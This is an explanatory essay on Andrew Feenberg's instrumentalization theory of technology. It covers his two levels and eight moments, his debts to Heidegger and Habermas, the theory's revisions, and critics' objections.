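# Andrew Feenberg's instrumentalization theory: primary and secondary instrumentalization

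## Why Feenberg describes technology at two levels

Instrumentalization theory is the American philosopher Andrew Feenberg's account of what technology is and how societies shape it. Feenberg (born 1943) holds that a full description of any technology has two levels. In primary instrumentalization, people separate a thing from its surroundings, keep only what is useful about it, and take a detached position from which to control it. In secondary instrumentalization, they make the result into a working device with a place in nature, among other devices and in a way of life. Feenberg's example in *Critical Constructivism* is lumber. Cutting down a tree and stripping off its branches and bark is primary. Choosing which trees to cut and how wide and thick to make the boards is secondary, and depends on law and on how people build houses. Each level has four operations. Since 2017, Feenberg has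 called the two levels causal and cultural functionalization.

Feenberg wrote his doctorate under Herbert Marcuse, a philosopher of the Frankfurt School. This group of German social theorists turned Marx's criticism of capitalism into a criticism of modern reason and technology. Feenberg also took part in the Paris uprising of May 1968, which, according to Kirkpatrick's *Technical politics* (2020), gave him a lasting conviction that people can radically transform capitalist societies. His main books on technology are *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991), *Alternative Modernity* (1995), *Questioning Technology* (1999), *Transforming Technology* (2002) and *Technosystem* (2017).

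Feenberg's theory responds to a dispute between two groups that rarely read each other's work. Philosophers of modernity treat technology as a single, mostly threatening force with its own character. Sociologists and historians of technology study individual cases, such as bicycles, missiles or power grids, and find people arguing over designs. Feenberg thinks each group describes half of technology and mistakes it for the whole.

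### Heidegger, Habermas and the charge of essentialism

Feenberg takes the idea of enframing from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who used the word for the way the world, including human beings, appears to people in the modern age as raw material waiting to be used. Heidegger contrasts a Greek craftsman, who brings out what silver can become when he makes a chalice, with the engineers of a dam, who see the Rhine as a supply of power. In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, Feenberg accepts much of this. He agrees that tools are not neutral and that people who keep choosing machines over every alternative make many other choices without noticing.

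Feenberg objects that Heidegger's account of technology is too abstract. It gives no way to distinguish electricity from atom bombs, since it treats both as expressions of the same enframing. It also leaves unclear whether the solution would be a new attitude or new machines. If a new attitude were enough, every power station could stay as it is, a view Feenberg thinks a generation of environmental politics has refuted.

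Feenberg draws on Jürgen Habermas, the best-known thinker of the Frankfurt School's second generation, for the other half of his account, which concerns the person who acts. In his early work, Habermas separated "work", in which people try to control something successfully, from "interaction", in which they try to understand one another. Later he described money and power as "media", ways of coordinating people without discussion. For example, a buyer and a seller only need to agree on a price. Habermas thinks these media do harm when they spread into the lifeworld, his term for family, education, public debate and the other settings in which people ought to settle things by talking. His remedy is to keep the media within their proper bounds.

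Feenberg borrows the idea of a detached, success-seeking actor from this account. He objects that Habermas treats technology as neutral as long as it stays within its bounds, and has nothing to say about what happens inside them. Feenberg has to partly reconstruct Habermas's view because, as he admits, Habermas wrote almost nothing about technology in his major later works. Feenberg therefore relies on an early essay, "Technology and Science as Ideology", and argues that its scheme still underlies the mature theory.

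Feenberg calls Heidegger and Habermas essentialists because they explain technology by a few fixed traits that stand outside history. He accepts that technical action has some common traits, since otherwise nobody could tell it apart from prayer or conversation. But he objects that the two try to derive a whole theory of history from those traits.

The American philosopher Albert Borgmann applies this style of criticism to ordinary objects. He uses the term "device paradigm" for the pattern by which modern technology delivers a good while hiding the means of delivery. A wood stove stands in the middle of the room, and someone has to keep fetching wood for it. A furnace supplies the same heat from discreet outlets without anyone's effort. Similarly, fast food supplies calories without the family dinner, and the family loses an evening ritual that held it together. Borgmann grants that many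 devices are improvements, but he fears the spread of the pattern to every part of life, which leaves people with possession and control but little involvement with one another.

Borgmann extended the criticism to computer networks, where, he argued, people become disposable experiences for each other, turned on and off like a tap. Feenberg finds a large element of truth in this, but notes that the engineers behind the French Teletel network and the Internet meant them for distributing data. Users filled them with conversation, and later designs accommodated that use. In 1995 he also studied an online discussion group for people with ALS, a fatal paralysing disease. About 500 patients and caregivers read it, and dozens wrote in it about dependency, sex and dying with a frankness that he attributes partly to the medium. The group counts against the idea that the general drift of modern life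 follows from the device, because the same equipment supported both these frank exchanges and the thin contact Borgmann describes, though one good case does not refute his claim about the drift itself.

### What constructivism adds and what it loses

The evidence that users and other groups remake technologies comes mostly from constructivism, the view in technology studies that social actors, and not technical logic alone, settle how artefacts are designed. Its central thesis is underdetermination, which holds that technical considerations rule out many designs but do not single out one. In *Modernity Theory and Technology Studies*, Feenberg uses the best-known case, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's history of the bicycle. Early bicycles meant different things to two groups, so each saw different problems in much the same assembly of parts, and solving those problems led to different machines.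 Comparing the machines' efficiency could not settle which was better, because the groups disagreed about what a bicycle was for.

If that is right, technical development has no fixed track along which societies can be ranked from less to more advanced. Feenberg welcomes this conclusion but thinks constructivists give up too much to reach it. Many of them decline to use large categories such as class, culture or rationalization as explanations, and instead try to explain those categories through local case studies. They can then no longer give a general account of what separates modern societies from earlier ones. Feenberg is sure that modern societies do differ, above all in extending technical control from nature to human beings.

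The method also makes it hard to criticize anyone. Constructivists follow a principle of symmetry, under which researchers treat the winners and losers of a controversy alike and don't judge them by the outcome. Harry Collins and Pinch applied it to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol had opposed a launch in cold weather because they distrusted the rubber seals, and managers overruled them. Collins and Pinch concluded that the decision was reasonable at the time because the seals were one known problem among many and nobody had solid data against flying. Feenberg replies that this account overlooks an asymmetry within the company, where managers demanded numbers and discounted what an experienced engineer, Roger Boisjoly, had seen. He asks whether they would have insisted on numbers if they had not had a schedule to keep. Feenberg acknowledges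 that he made no independent study of the accident, so the case is more an illustration of his worry than proof of it.

The other thing lost is an account of unequal power. Actor-network theory, the French branch of the field, explains an actor's power by the number of allies the actor has enlisted. Feenberg answers that capitalism determines beforehand who can enlist many allies. He asserts this structural view of capitalism there without arguing for it, appealing to social science from Adam Smith to Thomas Piketty.

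### The argument for two levels

Feenberg wants to keep the philosophers' general account of modern technology and the sociologists' evidence that designs could have been otherwise. His reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Technical action has constant features. In every society people isolate things, simplify them, hold themselves apart from them and exploit the way they behave.
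2. No device consists of those features alone.
3. What completes a device varies from one society to another.
4. An account of technology must therefore include both the constant features and what completes them.

Feenberg's refrigerator example, in *The Rational Critique of Rationality*, supports the middle steps of the argument. Engineers build a refrigerator from motors, circuits, insulation and a special gas, and very little about these elements is social. But a refrigerator must have a definite size, and someone who knew everything about the elements would still not know how big to make it. That depends on the size of a standard family and on shopping habits. Refrigerators are smaller where people shop daily on foot than where they drive to the shops once a week.

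An essentialist of Habermas's kind can accept all these facts and still reject the second premise in the sense Feenberg needs. On this view, the size of a refrigerator is a circumstance of its use, and the technology itself is the cooling mechanism, which an engineer can describe completely without mentioning families. Similarly, a triangle drawn on paper must have some colour, but colour is not part of geometry.

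Feenberg's first reply is that the engineer's description is an abstraction, like the perfect market in an economics textbook. Such an abstraction is useful and true in its way, but real markets still involve politics and custom, and what a discipline leaves out can still be part of the thing it studies. The essentialist can dismiss this reply, since geometry is also an abstraction.

The other reply is harder to evade. The essentialists want to explain modernity, but a feature common to all societies cannot by itself explain what is peculiar to one of them. Feenberg points out that people throughout history have commonly reduced things to raw material, measured and planned, and put some people in charge of others. These practices play a larger part in modern societies, and that has social causes. A critic who moves directly from the constant features to the troubles of modern life has added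 social content without saying so. The reply leaves open what the word "essence" ought to cover, so someone could still reserve it for the primary level, provided that they drew no conclusions about modern society from that level alone.

Heidegger's defenders would object to the first premise. Heidegger thought enframing belongs to the modern age, not to all technical action, and was absent from ancient Greek craft. Thomson (2000), in *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology*, argues on these grounds that Feenberg has misread Heidegger. By the "essence" of technology, Heidegger meant the way things show up for people in a given epoch. This has a history and may come to an end, so his position may be closer to constructivism than to essentialism. It also follows that no group of people can control how things show up, however democratically they design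 their machines. Thomson (2025), in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, still reads Heidegger as a thinker about a historical mode of disclosure.

Thomson returned to the charge of essentialism in a second article, also from 2000, and Feenberg replied in *The Ontic and the Ontological in Heidegger's Philosophy of Technology*. Feenberg notes that Thomson concedes Heidegger judged particular technologies badly. He argues that those judgments follow from Heidegger's general conception of how things show up, so a defender cannot give up the judgments and keep the conception intact. Thomson seems right about the essentialist label, since Heidegger holds that enframing began and may end, and so does not appeal to traits outside history. But Feenberg's practical complaint still holds, because on Heidegger's account no change of design within the modern age makes a difference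 to what matters most.

### Technical code, formal bias and operational autonomy

If technical considerations don't fully determine a design, people have to decide the rest. Feenberg uses three terms to describe how people make these decisions and whom the decisions favour.

A technical code is a rule that translates social requirements into technical specifications. The code for household refrigerators, for example, translates assumptions about family life into a storage capacity. Codes can change. When scientists found that the usual refrigerant gas was destroying the ozone layer, environmentalists voiced the public's fear of skin cancer, governments responded with regulations, and engineers developed new procedures to meet them. Once a code is established, people tend to forget where it came from and see the specification as purely technical.

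Formal bias comes from how a rational system is designed and placed in society, without any prejudiced belief or irrational step. Feenberg contrasts it with "substantive" bias, the open belief that some people are inferior. His model is Marx's analysis of wages. Marx assumed that employers pay the full market value of labour, but they still profit because they also set the length of the working day. Red-lining in mortgage lending and insurance works similarly. An unprejudiced clerk can apply a rule that classes certain districts as bad risks, with highly prejudicial results.

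Operational autonomy is managers' freedom to make technical decisions without answering to those affected. Feenberg's example is the large internet companies, which designed their platforms to harvest personal data for targeted advertising without giving users a say. Managers who have this freedom tend to choose designs that preserve it. For instance, machines that take little skill to operate make workers cheaper to employ, easier to supervise, and less able to contest how the factory is run.

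This last idea helps Feenberg explain why Soviet factories were much like American ones. If what completes a device varies with society, they should have differed. He argues that Soviet planners imported Western machinery and Western management together, and that the machinery brought the old division between managers and managed into the new society. This makes the third premise compatible with the historical record, but because the Soviets copied Western industry, we cannot tell from that record how different an independently designed industry would have been. Feenberg concedes that neither Russian nor Chinese communism produced a fundamentally distinctive set of devices. He bases his case on smaller differences in medical care, education, work and the treatment of nature, and on the possibility that these will grow.

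## The four primary and four secondary moments

Feenberg divides each of his two levels into four "moments", by which he means distinguishable aspects of technical action rather than points in time. He defines all eight in *From Essentialism to Constructivism* and uses the same scheme in *Questioning Technology*. Each secondary moment reconnects, in a new form, something that the corresponding primary moment separated.

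| Concerns | Primary moment | Secondary moment | What the pair separates and reconnects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Decontextualization | Systematization | A thing and its surroundings |
| Object | Reductionism | Mediation | A thing's useful qualities and its other qualities |
| Subject | Autonomization | Vocation | The actor and what the actor works on |
| Subject | Positioning | Initiative | The people in control and the people they control |

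The subject is the person or organization that acts, and the object is whatever the subject acts on, which may be another person. Decontextualization and reductionism correspond roughly to parts of Heidegger's enframing, while autonomization and positioning describe the kind of action that Habermas associated with money and power. Feenberg calls these four moments "reifying", meaning they turn something with a history and relationships into a mere thing. The secondary moments come from neither thinker, since Feenberg criticizes both for stopping at the primary level.

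### Decontextualization and systematization

Decontextualization means separating a thing from the setting in which people find it, so that it can enter a technical system. In Feenberg's example of the knife, a sharp rock has some role in nature, but a person who sees that its edge cuts can treat sharpness as a property in its own right and use it elsewhere. Similarly, the inventor of the wheel took roundness from a tree trunk. Feenberg thinks people build technology out of such fragments of nature.

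Systematization means combining isolated technical objects and re-embedding them in their natural environment. For example, someone joins a wheel, a handle and a container to make a wheelbarrow, then paints it to protect it from rust. Modern societies rely heavily on this process because their networks are tightly coupled. In Feenberg's view, traditional societies connected their tools more loosely to each other but adapted them better to nature.

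Systematization is not obviously social, since paint, for example, prevents rust in any society. Feenberg concedes this in passing when he says that the secondary moments are transparently social "with the exception of some types of systematization". So "secondary" cannot simply mean "social". This is a problem for a common restatement of the theory, found in *Between Reason and Experience*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Feenberg's book of that name. The reviewer equates the primary level with functional rationality and the secondary level with social meaning, and counts an artefact as functionally rational if its design exploits the causal properties of materials for some purpose. By that test, painting a wheelbarrow belongs to the primary level, but Feenberg places it at the secondary level.

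Other cases of systematization are clearly social. Feenberg notes that manufacturers now make wheelbarrows for working adults, while the Aztecs, who did not use wheels for transport, made small ones as toys for children. In *Thinking About Design*, Feng and Feenberg (2008) compare the Netherlands and North America, which have combined similar bicycles with different roads. The bicycle is an important means of transport in Dutch cities partly because of another technology, the road with cycle lanes, and partly because drivers there accept cyclists as legitimate road users. In North America the word "road" brings cars to mind, and cyclists have to fight for space.

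In large organizations, people also disagree about where the system ends. In Feenberg's example, a company's managers may see the union and the town as part of its environment. But the workers may have a different idea of what the company is, and the town may regard it as one part of a larger urban system. Laws and courts settle such disputes, and they have settled them differently in Europe and the United States.

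Systematization can therefore involve anything from technical matters such as rustproofing to politics, and only a study of the particular case can show where it falls in that range. Feenberg argues that technique is fundamentally social because its essence includes a secondary level. But if some of what happens at that level is purely technical, every device could need systematization without every device embodying social values.

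### Reductionism and mediation

Reductionism means stripping the separated thing down to its technically useful qualities. When a tree trunk becomes a wheel, it keeps its roundness but is no longer a habitat, a source of shade or a living member of its species. Feenberg calls the qualities that survive "primary" because they are primary for the person who wants to control the thing, since they make control possible. He calls the others "secondary", and these tie the thing to its past and to what it might have become on its own. Locke and other early modern philosophers used the same terms differently, to separate qualities that bodies have in themselves, such as shape, from those that depend on a perceiver, such as colour.

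Reductionism is easy to distinguish from decontextualization in theory, but the two overlap in Feenberg's examples. Decontextualization changes a thing's relation to its surroundings and need not change its own qualities. A museum that puts a chalice in a glass case, for instance, takes it out of its setting but preserves every scratch. In Feenberg's examples, however, anyone who takes sharpness from a rock is already disregarding its colour and weight, and two of the things the trunk loses, its role as a habitat and as a source of shade, are relations to its surroundings.

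Feenberg's later wording brings decontextualization and reduction closer together. A passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Feenberg's Rational Critique of Rationality* (2014) describes a single "initial insight" that depends on two conceptual operations, the first being decontextualization. Feng and Feenberg also treat separating and simplifying as parts of one process, by which people pick out the qualities that give an object its function. The two therefore seem best understood as aspects of one act, which the word "moment" allows. The main reason to keep both names is that the two moments need different remedies. For example, an axle and a coat of paint give a wheel new surroundings but no beauty or moral significance.

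Mediation gives the simplified object ethical and aesthetic qualities that fit it to a social world. Feenberg's example is an arrow, whose maker may choose a type of stone or feather partly for sharpness and size and partly for ritual reasons. A single choice of material serves both purposes, so the ritual meaning is not decoration added to a finished arrow.

Feenberg thinks all traditional cultures made things in this way, whereas modern industry treats the look of a product as packaging and leaves ethics to outside regulation. He calls the modern separation of technique from aesthetics artificial because nobody denies that ugly cities and workplaces are bad for the people in them. This argument is weak, since an essentialist could accept that people need beauty and still hold that beauty is no part of technology.

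Feenberg has better evidence in designs where a social demand changes how the thing works. He borrows "concretization" from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who used it for the process by which one structure comes to serve several functions. For example, the metal skin of a car keeps out the weather and reduces drag. Feenberg also applies the idea to social demands. In an energy-efficient house, the architect angles the building to the sun and places the glass so that the house helps to heat itself. We can still distinguish the environmental value from the heating function in thought, but no separate part of the house carries the value. The example also counts against the assumption that values always reduce efficiency. Feenberg accepts that in many other cases values remain external to the design and efficiency suffers as a result.

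### Autonomization and vocation

Autonomization means shielding the actor from the effects of the action on its object. Feenberg explains it by analogy with Newton's third law, that every action has an equal and opposite reaction. Ordinary human relations work somewhat like this, since friendly remarks tend to get friendly replies and rude remarks unpleasant ones. Technical action delays or disperses the reaction. A hunter feels only a slight pressure on his shoulder as the rabbit dies, and a driver hears only a faint rustle of wind while sending a ton of steel speeding down the road. Feenberg extends the point to administration. A manager who speeds up an assembly line, for instance, does not have to keep pace with it.

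Vocation is the way practising a technique shapes the person who practises it. Feenberg returns to the example of the man with the rifle. Firing one shot changes him little, but if he hunts for a living, he will acquire a hunter's attitudes and dispositions and join a community with its own relation to the animals and their world. The same example can therefore illustrate both moments.

Feenberg's claim that vocation overcomes autonomization seems too strong. The recoil comes from a single shot, while the hunter's character forms over many years of hunting. The rabbit is no more able to act on him once he has become a hunter. A skilled hunter might come to respect the animal and shoot less often, but he might also become indifferent to its death. Vocation shows that technical actors are changed by what they do, but not that they become more responsive to what they act on.

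The word "vocation" is ambiguous in a related way. Feenberg defines it neutrally, as the effect that the tools of a trade have on those who use them. By that definition, forty years of repetitive factory work is a vocation, since it affects the worker. But he uses the term with approval, for crafts that develop a person's abilities and sense of responsibility. He says some traditional cultures, such as the Japanese, saw even humble techniques as a "way", while most industrial societies reserve the idea of vocation for professions such as medicine.

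Feenberg tentatively suggests that wage labour explains the decline of vocation. Temporary employment under a manager replaced the independent producer's lifelong craft, so skills shaped workers less and workers had less responsibility for quality. He dates the decisive break to the spread of Taylorism, a system of management that divides work into simple, closely timed steps. If he is right, the decline results from how capitalist firms organize work, and a different economy could reverse it.

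### Positioning and initiative

Positioning means placing oneself so that the object's own laws or tendencies yield the result one wants. Feenberg quotes Francis Bacon, the English philosopher of science: "Nature to be commanded must be obeyed." A clockmaker hangs a pendulum to use gravity to keep time, without changing the law of gravity. An investor cannot redesign a market but can buy in the right place at the right time. Feenberg compares positioning to navigation.

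He thinks the management of labour has a similar structure. Managers cannot operate workers like machines, but they can arrange matters so that workers carry out a plan they would not otherwise have chosen. Companies influence consumers in the same way through product design. Much of the theory's political significance depends on this extension from pendulums to people, but the analogy is weaker here because workers, unlike pendulums, can understand what a manager is doing and respond to it.

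Feenberg calls that response initiative. It covers what people subject to technical control do on their own account, such as cooperating freely or putting a device to unplanned uses. His example of cooperation is collegiality, the self-organization found among teachers and doctors, which he thinks could reduce alienation if it were reformed and adopted in other workplaces.

Feenberg's main example of unplanned use is Teletel, a French data network. Its engineers considered computing resources so precious that only valuable information should circulate on it, but users filled it with conversation, and it became, in his phrase, "the world's first and largest electronic singles bar". Designers then adapted the network. Eventually the accepted idea of a computer changed too, and nobody would now describe its main functions without mentioning communication, which most experts had once considered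 marginal.

"Resistance" is the wrong word for what these people did, since teachers who organize their own work are not resisting anything and Teletel's users were mostly looking for company. It is harder to say whether their initiative is part of the technology itself, partly because Feenberg describes initiative in two ways.

*From Essentialism to Constructivism* assigns positioning to the people in charge and initiative to the people under them. In a note to *Modernity Theory and Technology Studies*, Feenberg instead describes positioning as occupying the "driver's seat", the place from which technical action is possible. Initiative is then what the person in that seat does. On this account, a computer user is both positioned in front of the machine and able to take initiatives through it, and the designer decides how many it allows.

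Feenberg applies this version to a dispute over online education. Corporate strategists, legislators and university administrators wanted automated courses that would replace much face-to-face teaching at a lower cost. Students on these courses deal with menus, exercises and questionnaires. Many faculty members preferred software that let students and teachers talk to one another, for example in discussion forums where people post at different times. Both designs put a person in front of a screen, so the original positioning is similar, but the faculty's design gives students far more scope for initiative. An observer can compare how much initiative each design allows even before anyone has used it in an unexpected way.

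The preface to *Questioning Technology* helps to connect the two accounts by distinguishing dominant actors, who plan technical systems, from subordinate actors, who work or live inside them and try to adapt them to their own purposes. Most people are subordinate actors most of the time, though the same person can be both. For instance, a worker may notice that a new machine takes skill and initiative away from the shop floor, while the manager sees only that it is more efficient. Designers eventually incorporate what subordinate actors learn and want into later designs, as they did with Teletel, so initiative begins with people and then becomes part of the device.

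Designers never respond to some user initiatives. Feng and Feenberg still count what users do after a product's release as further secondary instrumentalization, even if the design doesn't change. This requires them to define technology to include patterns of use. The choice is reasonable, but it makes the claim that technology is social true partly by definition. The claim that users sometimes change a technology's design is narrower and more informative, and Teletel is good evidence for it.

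### The refrigerator at both levels

Feng and Feenberg show how both levels operate in a single product. They begin with what they call technical elements, which are useful properties of things together with the simplest devices that exploit them. To notice such an element, people have to see the world in terms of what they can do with it and see themselves as detached from the things they manipulate. So even the primary level involves both an object and a subject.

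Engineers can break each component of a refrigerator down into still simpler elements taken from nature. For instance, an engineer who chooses a refrigerant because it absorbs heat as it evaporates separates it from its other roles and disregards most of its other qualities. The same elements could serve very different societies, but Feng and Feenberg do not consider even this stage completely neutral. People develop ways of keeping things cold only for goals their society accepts, and elements from a long engineering tradition may reflect earlier social choices.

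The engineer then has to combine the elements, and the secondary level becomes more important. The components must be compatible with each other and with the surrounding technical environment, such as the electricity supply, and the design must also meet constraints concerning natural hazards, law, ethics and appearance. Feng and Feenberg call the set of technically feasible options the "design space", which shrinks as designers add social requirements. Designers consider only a small part of this space because they dismiss many workable options without feeling any need to explain why.

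The clearest social choice is the refrigerator's size, which reflects family life and shopping habits. The engineer can calculate how much insulation or power it needs only after someone has chosen the volume. That choice appears in the specification as a storage capacity, which looks like any other engineering quantity.

Feng and Feenberg do not say which secondary moment the refrigerator's size belongs to. It is closer to systematization than to mediation, since capacity is hardly an ethical or aesthetic quality. Where people shop once a week by car, the refrigerator has to work together with the car and the shop, and hold what people bring home in one trip. If the size does belong to systematization, the example is further evidence that systematization can be social even when it looks like a problem of fitting devices together. We learn much less from it about vocation, since owning a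 refrigerator does little to form a person.

The dispute over refrigerants and the ozone layer shows how a settled design choice can be reopened. For a long time, designers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) without treating this as a decision. In Feenberg's terms, they had reduced the gas to its usefulness for cooling and left out other qualities, including its effect on the ozone layer. The damage was also slow and dispersed, so the people who made and used refrigerators did not feel it when they acted. The controversy suddenly enlarged the design space.

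## How Feenberg revised the theory and answered objections

Feenberg took most of the 1990s to develop the eight moments, and he has since changed both the names of the two levels and his account of how they are related. The theory began as part of a case for democratic socialism. In *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991), Feenberg rejected two established views. "Instrumental" theories treat technologies as neutral tools that serve whatever ends people choose. "Substantive" theories, which he found in Heidegger and the French thinker Jacques Ellul, treat technology as a cultural force that reshapes society whatever its users intend. He objected that, on both views, people can accept technology or limit where it spreads but cannot redesign it. He therefore needed an account of where redesign could begin.

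In *Critical Constructivism*, a 2020 retrospective essay, Feenberg recalls that he started with only two primary operations, decontextualization and reduction, both concerning the object. He paired them with two secondary operations, which placed the object in a network of other things and gave it a social meaning. In *Alternative Modernity* (1995), he also distinguished "system congruent" design, which fits devices to one another, from "expressive" design, which builds ethical and aesthetic meaning into them. By *Questioning Technology* (1999), he had all four pairs. In *Transforming Technology* (2002), a revised edition of the 1991 book, he kept the pairs and renamed the two styles of design "system-centered" and "mediation-centered".

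Araujo (2025), in *Teoría crítica de la tecnología*, compares Feenberg's work to layers of sediment. The deepest layer comes from Marx, the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács and the Frankfurt School, especially Marcuse. Above it lie Heidegger and the Japanese philosopher Kitarō Nishida, and Feenberg also draws on Simondon and on technology studies. Araujo traces the theory's two levels to Marcuse, who called modern society "one-dimensional" because it treats productivity and profit as the only rational basis for organizing life. On her reading, Feenberg thought Marcuse had gone only halfway, so he paired the process that strips objects of aesthetic and spiritual qualities with another that gives them values.

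### The claim that capitalism eliminates the secondary level

In his earliest accounts of the theory, Feenberg argued that capitalism eliminated secondary instrumentalizations. On this view, capitalist technology consists of calculation and control, without the meanings and responsibilities that other societies built into their tools.

But the claim contradicts Feenberg's own premise that no working machine consists of the primary level alone, and his case against Heidegger and Habermas depends on that premise. Capitalist factories are full of working machines, and if capitalism eliminated the secondary level, those machines would have only the primary level. The essentialists would then be right about modern technology, which they most wanted to explain.

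It also implies that the two levels can exist apart, and therefore that one may come before the other. The words "primary" and "secondary" also suggest a sequence. Many readers concluded that the levels were successive stages, in which engineers first build a purely technical device and society then adapts it. The Frailest Thing still called them "two stages" in 2014, when summarizing one of Feenberg's later articles. Feenberg's wording in that article makes the mistake easy, because he writes that people have to connect the object with existing devices and systems "before it can be developed as a working artifact".

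Feenberg wants to show that social choices affect the technical mechanism itself. Mistaking the first stage for a purely technical one has political consequences, because it implies that the public has no role in that stage and can only comment on a mechanism that engineers have already settled.

### The correction of 2002

In *Transforming Technology*, Feenberg calls the distinction between the levels "analytic", meaning that we can tell them apart in thought although they never occur separately, much as we can distinguish a note's pitch from its loudness.

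Feenberg's example is carpentry. Carpenters have to see wood as a resource and notice its "affordances", the things it allows them to do. Without this attitude, nobody would have thought of making a saw, but the attitude does not determine how the saw is made. Whether a saw cuts on the push or on the pull, for instance, depends on the society that produces it. Nor does the attitude explain how a life of working with wood forms a carpenter's hands, reflexes, language and personality. Feenberg compares technology to literature. Literature requires imagination, but a definition that mentioned only imagination would leave out novels, tragedies, markets and careers.

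The correction was incomplete, because the same book keeps much of the older language. Feenberg calls decontextualization "only the starting point in technical development" and describes technologies as recovering what they have lost "as they develop". He also writes that capitalism works by "partially suppressing" the secondary moments. This claim is milder than saying capitalism eliminates them, but it still suggests that capitalist technology has less of the secondary level than other technology.

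That does not fit Feenberg's own account of the individual moments. He says capitalism greatly enlarges systematization where it connects devices with one another, but restricts it where the well-being of workers and nature is at stake. Vocation and mediation, by contrast, largely disappear from industry. Because capitalism affects the moments differently, a critic has to assess each one separately.

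### Lumber and the analytic reading

Feenberg states the correction most plainly in the 2020 essay, where he says that primary and secondary instrumentalization are aspects of a single process and that capitalism replaces many traditional secondary instrumentalizations with new ones.

Feenberg uses lumber as an example. He argues that the legal and material requirements of the construction system are present from the start, and that they determine which trees loggers cut down and how wide and thick the boards will be. Without those requirements, a felled and stripped tree would not be lumber. Felling and stripping the tree, which is primary, is therefore not a separate stage that comes before builders decide what to do with the wood, which is secondary.

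The example also illustrates substitution. A traditional woodcutter might have followed religious rules about which trees to spare. A modern timber company follows forestry law and produces boards in the sizes builders order. The company has replaced one set of social requirements with another, and its work is never purely technical.

The lumber example is good support for the claim that no part of the process is purely primary. But it is false that every secondary instrumentalization is present from the beginning. The users of Teletel, for example, filled the network with conversation after its engineers had built it. Feenberg needs only the first claim, which allows social requirements to arrive late as long as some were there from the start.

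Feenberg claims more than he needs to when he adds that the secondary operations determine the primary ones. The strength and grain of wood also limit the kinds of buildings people can design. If the two levels are aspects of one process, neither should simply determine the other.

### New names for the two levels

Readers continued to treat the levels as stages, so in *Technosystem* (2017) Feenberg replaced the original terms with causal and cultural functionalization. Araujo explains the later versions as attempts to avoid names that imply a sequence or a ranking, and to describe in more detail how values enter a design. The word "functionalization" helps because nothing has a function unless somebody wants it to do something, so even the causal level involves a judgement about what matters.

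Feenberg thinks his old terms misled people because many assume that causes belong to nature while meanings are mere conventions. This assumption seems to explain why a machine that works in New York also works in Beijing. He replies that the separation of causes from meanings has a social history. A totem pole and a television are both media of communication, but only the television is easy to describe as a complex causal mechanism without mentioning its place in society. Such descriptions became possible when modern societies set up technical disciplines modelled on natural science.

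"Causal" and "cultural" are exactly the words someone with this assumption would choose. They also fit some of the moments badly. Rustproofing, for example, was a secondary operation in the old scheme, so it presumably now counts as cultural, although it works the same way everywhere. The new names remove the suggestion of a time order, but they make it easier to think that one level is physical and the other social. Feenberg says he does not yet know whether they will end the misreading.

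### What remains of the criticism of capitalism

The correction means Feenberg has to give up one argument. When he held that capitalism eliminated the secondary level, he could call capitalist technology incomplete by the standards of technology itself. He did not have to defend any particular values, because his objection was that values were missing. This argument fails once he accepts that every device has a secondary level. An assembly line, for example, is connected to other systems, embodies a view of how people should work and shapes the people who work on it. A critic now has to show that its values are bad or that the wrong people chose them.

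Feenberg can still argue that the wrong people chose them. His claim that managers use their operational autonomy to preserve that autonomy never depended on elimination. Another argument in *Transforming Technology* also survives. Feenberg points out that workers and the victims of pollution usually have no part in the original design, so their demands reach engineers later, as regulations. Manufacturers then add a catalytic converter to an engine that was designed without regard to exhaust fumes. The extra cost makes it look as if clean air requires sacrificing efficiency, but he thinks the problem is that the demand came too late. By contrast, he later cites the electric car as a design that combines the demands of environmentalists and commuters.

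This criticism concerns which requirements enter a design and when, so it is compatible with the view that some requirements always enter. It is also more specific than the old criticism, since we can compare designs that met a demand from the beginning with designs that engineers had to alter. But the comparison will not always favour Feenberg. He says that humane and environmental requirements need not reduce productive efficiency "so long as" engineers meet them through concretization, redesign in which one structure serves several purposes. Whether engineers can do this is a technical question, and in some cases they will not be able to.

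The correction makes the criticism of capitalism easier to defend but harder to carry out, because critics have to proceed case by case and need a standard for judging the values that capitalism puts in place of the older ones.

### Kirkpatrick on the choice of values

Kirkpatrick (2015), in *Feenberg Between Instrumentalism and Substantivism*, asks what that standard is. He distinguishes Feenberg's goal of democratic decisions about technology from his goal of technology that embodies more humane values. Formal procedures might secure democratic decisions, but more humane technology requires some account of what the humane values are. Kirkpatrick thinks Feenberg leaves this to an aesthetic critique of design. That assumes political, ethical and aesthetic values naturally belong together, which may be untrue.

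The objection applies to the secondary level because Feenberg groups ethical and aesthetic qualities in a single moment, mediation. A traditional craftsman who followed the customs of his community may have had no reason to separate them, but a beautiful factory can still be a tyrannical place to work. Kirkpatrick recommends that critics stop looking for a more humane version of Heidegger's enframing and limit themselves to clarifying the place of design in a more progressive relationship between people, nature and society.

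Feenberg partly answers this in the 2020 essay, although he says there that he has refrained from addressing criticisms directly. He argues that democracy is more than a procedure. People who live with a technology know about harms that its designers overlooked, so consulting them changes what gets built. In Flint, Michigan, residents noticed the colour and smell of their tap water, and a scientist who helped them found that it contained lead. The scientist's tests treated lead as an element with a certain atomic weight, while the residents saw it as a threat to their children's growing brains and a symptom of racial discrimination. Concepts such as health allow the two sides to understand each other, and experts can then translate a complaint into a technical specification.

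On this view, the values come from people's experience, so philosophers do not have to supply a list. This answer works well for Flint, where nobody would defend lead in drinking water. Feenberg recognizes that the public can also be wrong, as in the movement against vaccination, and he requires challenges to experts to "uncover actual problems capable of solution". This test excludes false beliefs, but it provides no way to choose between two real problems when solving one makes the other worse. For example, residents may want both cheap electricity and an unspoiled valley. Kirkpatrick's question therefore remains open for such conflicts, where people most need an answer.

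### Kochan on rationality and society

Another objection comes from the constructivist side. In *Feenberg and STS* (science and technology studies), Kochan (2006) argues that Feenberg still protects part of reason from society. In *Questioning Technology*, Feenberg separated formal principles of rationality from their application and said there was no risk of confusing the principles with social interests. Kochan takes this to mean that ideology affects reason only when people apply it, so the principles themselves lie outside society. If he is right, the idea of two stages returns in another form, with pure reason first and social influence afterwards.

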